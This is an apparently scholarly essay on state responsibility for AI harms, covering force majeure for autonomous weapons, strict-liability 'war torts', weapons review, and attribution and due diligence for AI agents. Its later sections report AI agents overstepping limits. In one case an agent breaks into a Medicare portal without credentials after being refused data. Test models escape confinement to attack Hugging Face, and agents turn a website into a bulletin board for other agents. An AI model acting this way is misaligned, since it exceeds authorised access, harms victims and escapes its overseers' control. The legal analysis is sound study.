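A state that has broken a rule may still plead force majeure. Article 23 of the ILC Articles requires an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that made compliance materially impossible. The plea fails if the situation was wholly or partly due to the state's own conduct, or if the state had assumed the risk.

A state cannot rely on force majeure just because compliance was difficult or the harm was unintended. In 1906 French officers at firing practice on a warship accidentally killed an American on a passing ship, and France paid compensation because they had been careless. By contrast, the International Law Commission accepted that force majeure might cover bombs released by accident from an aircraft in distress.

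Albader (2023), in *Exploring the Application of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, argues that a plea of force majeure should never succeed for autonomous weapons, because states know that such weapons malfunction. In 2007 a semi-autonomous weapon used by the South African army killed and wounded several of the army's own soldiers. Hacking is a harder case, because a state may be unable to stop it, but experts have warned about that too. Albader argues that even if a state could meet every other condition for the plea, it assumed the risk when it chose to deploy the weapon. She draws a comparison with the treaty on damage from space objects, under which a launching state must pay for any damage on the ground.

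Her argument from foreseeability is strong, at least for the kinds of failure that testers already know about. Her argument from assumed risk goes too far. According to the Commission, a state assumes a risk expressly, by agreement or by clear implication. If merely using a dangerous machine were enough, the air force that flew the aircraft in distress would have assumed the risk too, and the Commission's example would make no sense. The space treaty also weakens her argument, since states accepted that liability in writing and have signed nothing similar for autonomous weapons.

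Some lawyers would bar states from pleading force majeure in war, because they read the first Additional Protocol as making a state absolutely responsible for "all acts" of its armed forces. Albader disagrees and notes that Germany's military manual recognises force majeure in one situation, when enemy ships are unable to leave a port.

Pacholska distinguishes a simple mechanical malfunction, which lawyers usually treat as force majeure, from a flaw in a weapon's design, for which the state may be responsible. This distinction is harder to apply to AI, because image-recognition software that misidentifies a school as a barracks may have worked exactly as its developers built it. Pacholska asks whether false intelligence from an AI system is a technical error or a mistake of fact. She warns against treating every AI failure as a technical error, since lawyers have traditionally not regarded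 harm from such errors as a breach. Even if a state successfully pleads force majeure, Article 27 leaves open whether it must compensate for material loss.

### Crootof's "war torts"

Rebecca Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, proposes strict liability for autonomous weapons, under which states would have to pay without anyone having to prove carelessness. The state's only defence would be to show that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. Crootof defines war torts as serious violations of international humanitarian law for which a state is responsible, whereas an individual is responsible for a war crime.

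Her first reason is that victims could almost never prove who had been careless in designing, building or using an autonomous weapon, or that the carelessness had caused the harm. Second, domestic law often imposes strict liability on activities that remain dangerous however carefully people carry them out, and she counts the use of autonomous weapons among them. Third, a negligence rule encourages a state to be careful each time it uses a weapon, but strict liability also gives it a reason to use the weapon less often, because it pays for the accidents that care cannot prevent.

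Crootof thinks states object more to being blamed than to paying. The Aegis combat system on the US ship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 had mislabelled the airliner as a fighter jet. The crew authorised the shot despite data suggesting that the aircraft was no threat, and all 290 people on board died. Iran sued at the ICJ, and in 1996 the United States settled for $61.8 million without admitting fault. A category of wrong that carried no criminal stigma might have made it easier for the United States to accept responsibility.

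Crootof acknowledges the objection that states have no reason to agree. They have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for cross-border environmental damage, and few have entered into force. She replies that, for autonomous weapons, states would be worse off without an agreement. After a massacre that nobody intended, the public will demand that someone answer for it, and courts may stretch criminal law to find a culprit. She also points out that many states already compensate civilians voluntarily. But states usually make those payments without admitting legal responsibility, so the payments are weak evidence that states would accept a binding duty.

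She also considers the argument for waiting, which is that early rules could become outdated or discourage weapons that might one day spare more civilians than soldiers do. She answers that law can still steer the technology now, and that rules written after a disaster tend to be too broad. She would apply strict liability only to autonomous weapons because they are built to kill and can act independently of the person who deploys them. States could extend the scheme if it worked.

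Enforcement would need new institutions. Few powerful states accept the ICJ's general jurisdiction, governments often have political reasons not to sue, and individual victims rarely have the means to do so. Crootof suggests a special tribunal, with independent representatives who could bring claims on victims' behalf.

Her definition of a war tort raises a deeper problem. It covers only violations of international humanitarian law, and if Pacholska is right, Alpha commits none when its commander checks the target and makes a reasonable mistake. Compensating those villagers would then require a new duty to pay for harm from lawful attacks, whereas she says that holding states responsible would require only a clarification of existing law. Boutin suggests that governments discuss strict liability for military AI in the UN talks on conventional weapons. States have not adopted a strict liability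 regime for autonomous weapons.

### Breaches before the weapon is used

Boutin's own proposal works within existing law. She looks for the breach earlier, when a state develops or buys the system. Attribution is easy at that stage because officials make the decisions.

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Boutin argues that "means or method" can include software that is not itself a weapon, such as a program that recommends targets. She also relies on the duty in the Geneva Conventions to respect and ensure respect for their rules, and derives from this what she calls compliance by design. Under this approach, a state must build the law's requirements into a system from the start and test whether the system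 can meet them. If the system cannot, the state must stop the project or redesign it with enough human involvement.

A state that buys a system has the same duties. It must ask the manufacturer how the system works and run its own tests. Neither the complexity of the technology nor the manufacturer's secrecy excuses a failure to do so.

Gaeta notes that a weapon that is highly unpredictable in choosing its targets could be indiscriminate, and so unlawful to use. It might still be lawful where there are no civilians, so a review has to consider where the army means to use it.

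This approach could cover the harm to the villagers even if the sentries looked and the commander's mistake was reasonable. Suppose Alpha planned to use the system near villages but never tested whether its software could tell fighters from frightened people carrying farm tools. That failure could itself be a breach.

This approach has limits. Article 36 does not bind the United States or Israel, which have not joined the Protocol. It also sets no minimum level of reliability, so although a test might show that a system recognises lawful targets 80 per cent of the time, each state decides for itself whether that is enough. Little information is available about these decisions. Compensation would be harder still to obtain, because a state owes reparation only for injury that its wrongful act caused. The villagers' government would have to show that a proper review would have stopped the gun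 from flagging the villagers or kept it off the base.

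## Harm from AI that the state does not run, or cannot be shown to run

In June 2026 one of OpenAI's AI agents broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent first failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without an account or password, retrieved public and non-public data, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

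According to *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026), OpenAI discovered the intrusion 54 days later and took about another month to email the agency. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, described the breach in a speech at the UN and told OpenAI's chief executive that he was disappointed by the late disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). OpenAI apologised on 29 September (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

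Similar incidents occurred that year. According to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, the two OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July were being tested and had left their confined environment, and their developers had not anticipated this. Van Benthem's post on EJIL: Talk! also mentions a German website that OpenAI agents turned into a bulletin board for other agents, and four incidents involving an early version of Anthropic's Claude model.

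The Medicare breach is the most useful of these for testing the law, because the victim was a government and the company was foreign. This section applies the rules to the United States only as an illustration. Albanese's reported complaints were about OpenAI, and Cory Alpert wrote in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* that there was no suggestion Washington had ordered the intrusion. Van Benthem says only that such incidents might one day engage relations between states.

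### Whether the breach was an act of the United States

Article 5 covers bodies that exercise governmental authority. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a report by Chinese and European lawyers, gives three conditions for attribution under this article. For Article 5 to apply to OpenAI, American law would have to give the company public authority, the conduct would have to be an exercise of that authority, and OpenAI would have to be acting in that capacity. An internal test about medical spending does not qualify.

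OpenAI does work for the American government. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, as a step toward using their models on classified systems. But a company that exercises public authority in one activity can still act privately in another. Article 5 might apply if an OpenAI agent had broken into the portal while defending American networks under a contract that delegated that defense to the company.

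Article 8 covers private conduct on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The instructions in this case came from OpenAI, so Australia would have to show that the United States directed or controlled the operation. The leading case on control is *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had backed the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that financing, training and equipping the rebels, selecting their targets and planning their operations as a whole did not make their violations of international humanitarian law American acts. Attribution required the United States to have had effective control of the operations in which the violations occurred. The United States was still responsible for its own acts, including arming and training the rebels, which breached the ban on intervening in another state's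 affairs.

Chen and colleagues explain that a state with effective control of a cyber operation controls it from beginning to end and keeps the power to frustrate it. Their example is a state that secretly contracts a software company to put malicious code into a widely used program, oversees its production and makes sure the company distributes it to the intended targets.

Licensing a model falls well short of the control needed for attribution, because a licence lets the company operate without choosing what it does. Government funding is weaker support than the contras received, and even that was not enough to attribute their conduct to the United States. Officials may learn from safety testing what a model could do, but testing does not give them control over what the company later does with it. If officials ran the test themselves and their AI agent escaped, however, Article 4 would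 apply because those officials would be state organs.

The international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test, "overall control", in its *Tadić* judgment of 1999. A state meets it if it supports an organised armed group and helps to plan or coordinate the group's activities. Some lawyers think this test suits cyber operations better, because states often work through proxies. Chen and colleagues consider it premature to treat the test as the law. It would not help Australia much anyway, because OpenAI is not an armed group and nothing suggests that American officials helped to plan the agent's work.

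That leaves Article 11, under which a state can adopt private conduct as its own. Washington would have to do so clearly and at the highest level. Benefiting from the stolen data would not be enough. Some experts think a state might also adopt an operation by using its own cyber capabilities to protect the operation from attempts to stop it, but nobody has reported this here.

In August 2026, the United States created a programme under the White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* that lets vetted American companies carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. Federal officials must review each operation and give written approval and direction before the company acts, and the government keeps operational control, so the operation would be attributable to the United States under Article 8. Article 5 would probably apply too,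 since Chen and colleagues accept that an executive order or a contract can confer public authority. The memorandum does not mention AI, but Just Security notes that it does not exclude AI agents.

If an agent strayed, attribution could depend on which article applied. Suppose officials approve an attack on a fraud ring's server, and the company's agent moves on to a foreign ministry's network. Under Article 5, the second intrusion could be attributable to the state even though it exceeded the company's authority. Under Article 8, it probably would not be, unless the government had effective control of the operation as it unfolded. The memorandum requires companies to stop and report any activity outside the approved limits. An injured state could cite this requirement as evidence that officials kept control, but it would do little to restrain an agent that finished before anyone noticed.

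### The duty to prevent harm

The United States could also be responsible for its own failure to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by others, if it had a duty to take them (a duty of due diligence).

The classic case is *Corfu Channel* (1949). Two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and the ICJ could not establish who had laid them. It still held Albania responsible, because Albania must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships. The court said that a state must not "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts contrary to other states' rights.

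Australia would have difficulty showing that the United States knew about the intrusion. The ICJ would not presume that Albania knew about the mines because they were in its waters, but it allowed Britain to rely on indirect evidence. Lookouts on the Albanian coast could have seen anyone laying mines. Officials in Washington have no comparable view of an agent running on a company's servers, and OpenAI itself did not discover the intrusion until August. The European members of Chen's group think a state must at least stop a wrongful cyber operation that is still under way. By August there was probably nothing left to stop, since OpenAI found no sign that the agent had established lasting access.

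Australia would have a stronger argument that the United States should have regulated AI developers earlier. States must ensure that activities under their jurisdiction do not cause harm across borders. Gupta argues on Verfassungsblog for applying this duty to rogue AI systems. Another essay on Just Security says that states "arguably" have to prevent or mitigate harm from agents developed on their territory, including harm from malfunctions.

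A state's duty depends on what it knows and what it can do. Gupta expects governments to argue that they did their best or that nobody could have foreseen what an opaque system would do, but thinks they would at least have to show that they had some regulation in place. Luo (2026) suggests that states work through the companies that rent out computing power, which can identify customers, keep records and restrict access. The state's demands on these companies would depend on factors such as how severe and likely the harm is and how much control the provider has. These measures might not have prevented the Medicare breach, because the customer was a well-known company running an internal test.

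The agent entered the portal in June, before the attack on Hugging Face made headlines and before OpenAI's hijacking of the German website became public. The United States could therefore have said then, with some justification, that it had no specific warning of this kind of failure. A government would find that harder to say about a similar breach now.

### Precaution and the climate opinion

The ICJ's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change strengthens the argument for a duty to regulate. The Court said that customary law requires states to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment, and that the standard is stringent for climate change. A state can breach this duty by failing to regulate private companies' emissions. The Court also said that licensing fossil fuel exploration and subsidising fossil fuels may be wrongful.

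On this reasoning, a state is responsible for its own decisions about private emissions, although the emissions do not become acts of the state. Licensing or funding an AI developer without requiring safeguards might therefore breach a duty of due diligence, even though it would not give the state effective control of the developer's agents. However, the opinion is about the environment and does not establish a duty to regulate AI. The Court could also rely on a strong scientific consensus on climate change, whereas there is no such consensus on the likelihood of an AI catastrophe.

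Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states must regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though nobody knows how large that risk is. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious and irreversible harm. They regard it as a general principle of international law that also applies outside environmental law. They combine it with the right to life, which requires states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them.

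The argument depends mostly on the status of the precautionary principle, whose exact legal content is still debated, as its proponents acknowledge. The climate opinion gives the argument some support, because the Court treated precaution as a guide to what due diligence requires, but that was again in environmental law. A common objection to human rights arguments is that a state owes these duties mainly to people within its jurisdiction, which makes it hard for foreigners to rely on them. This is less of a problem here because extinction would kill the state's own residents too, so the duty to protect them would be enough to require regulation.

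Australia could gain little from this argument because the Medicare breach threatened nobody's life. If the agent had read patient records, it would have affected the patients' privacy, but most of them were in Australia and outside American jurisdiction.

### Limits of due diligence

It is unclear whether due diligence is a binding rule for cyber operations. A UN expert group's 2015 report listed a version of it only as a voluntary norm, and in 2021 the United Kingdom said there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific customary rule. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* treats it as binding, but only for operations that affect another state's rights and have serious adverse consequences for that state. An intrusion that exposed some non-public statistics and left a test file on a server would probably not reach that threshold.

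The rules on transboundary harm largely define harm by its physical consequences, as Gupta points out, so they would more easily cover an AI agent that shut down a power station than one that copied a database. He considers it unsettled whether a state is responsible for failing to prevent purely digital harm.

An injured state might also win its case but receive little. In 2007 the ICJ held that the genocide at Srebrenica was not attributable to Serbia, because Serbia did not have effective control of the killings. The court also held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide, but it awarded Bosnia no compensation because Bosnia had not shown that Serbia could have averted the genocide by acting. Australia would similarly have to show that proper regulation would have stopped the agent. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) looks instead at compensation schemes for nuclear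 accidents and vaccine injuries as models for AI harm that crosses borders.

### Helping another state

Article 16 applies when one state helps another to commit a wrong. The assisting state must know the circumstances that make the act wrongful, and the act must also be wrongful if the assisting state were to commit it. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, the state must also give the help with a view to facilitating the wrongful act, and the help must actually contribute to it.

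Boutin applies this to states that share AI targeting technology. Suppose state A gives an ally, state B, software that identifies fighters from phone data. B's air force uses it in a city, where it regularly flags aid workers, and B attacks them without further checks. The strikes are B's acts. If A sees reports of these attacks and continues to update the software for the same campaign, it may be responsible for assisting. If A knew only that the software made mistakes in testing, Article 16 probably would not apply, because A would not have known that B was using it to attack civilians unlawfully.

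A's responsibility also depends on B having done something wrong. If B checked the targets properly and still made a reasonable mistake, then on Pacholska's view B has not broken the ban on attacking civilians, so A has not assisted a breach. If B fires but is excused for lack of intent, A may also avoid responsibility for supplying the software. Article 16 does not cover help given to companies or armed groups.

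### Proving who acted

Chen and colleagues distinguish technical attribution, which uses forensic evidence to trace an operation, from legal attribution, which treats conduct as a state's act. Governments also accuse one another publicly for political reasons, but an accusation does not create a legal right to retaliate.

AI agents can make the technical step harder. Scientific American reported that after the July attack, Hugging Face could see that an autonomous system had carried out many thousands of actions but did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI later identified the agent as its own. The Australian agency in the Medicare case also learned of the breach from OpenAI. A state that deliberately used such an agent would be unlikely to disclose it.

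Identifying the AI model used in an attack does not identify the attacker. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a China-linked group had used Claude, an American model, for a sophisticated espionage operation with minimal human input. An investigator who traced the activity to Claude would still have to find out who was using it and whether they worked for the Chinese state.

The state that makes the claim normally has to prove it. Some lawyers would reverse the burden, so that the state whose infrastructure the attack came from would have to show that it was not responsible, because it has better access to the evidence. Chen and colleagues find no basis in current law for reversing the burden. The standard of proof varies. The ICJ requires "fully conclusive" evidence of exceptionally grave wrongs, while a government that responds without going to court has no fixed standard to meet.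 If it takes countermeasures against the wrong state, it may commit a wrong of its own.

A victim might hack into foreign computers for evidence. The ICJ dealt with a similar problem in *Corfu Channel*, where Britain had swept the minefield without Albania's consent. The Court condemned the operation but relied on the evidence. Chen's group is divided over using unlawfully obtained evidence outside court. Its Chinese lawyers think a state should not base a public accusation on such evidence, while its European members think it may, though it must answer separately for how it got the evidence.

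### Three cyber operations

Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) divide attribution into three levels in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*. The technical level concerns which state's system carried out the operation. The operational level concerns which unit or commander deployed it, according to a documented authorisation. The command level concerns whether the commander knew, or should have known, what kinds of things the system would do, and failed to take reasonable steps to keep its use lawful.

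They apply the framework to Stuxnet, the worm found in an Iranian enrichment facility; NotPetya, malware that spread beyond Ukraine and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries; and Volt Typhoon, a hacking campaign inside American infrastructure that the United States attributes to China.

| Operation | Technical | Operational | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet (2010) | Strong | Unsatisfied | Unsatisfied |
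| NotPetya (2017) | Resolved | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Volt Typhoon (2024) | Weak | Undocumented | Unresolvable |

The ratings make state responsibility look harder to establish than it is. The command level comes from Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, and tests whether a commander is criminally liable. A state can be responsible even if no commander is criminally liable. The injured state also does not have to name the unit that acted, as long as the evidence shows that the unit was part of the state.

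In 2020, for example, American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over the NotPetya attack, citing reused code and infrastructure that overlapped with an earlier intrusion. If their accusation is correct, the attack was Russia's act under Article 4, even though no public record shows who authorised the malware to spread beyond Ukraine.

Malik and colleagues would require governments to notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising this kind of operation. Notification could help legislators hold their own government to account, but a foreign victim would see at most a redacted summary.

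Their account of Volt Typhoon needs correcting. They call it the most "AI-intensive" of the three cases and refer to its "AI-driven lateral movement" through American networks, citing a February 2024 advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners. The advisory describes intruders who used stolen credentials, typed commands by hand and relied on tools already present in the victims' systems. These methods made the intruders hard to trace, but they are not evidence of AI. Stuxnet and NotPetya spread automatically, but they followed instructions their programmers had written in advance. None of the three cases shows how investigators would trace an AI agent that chose its own targets.
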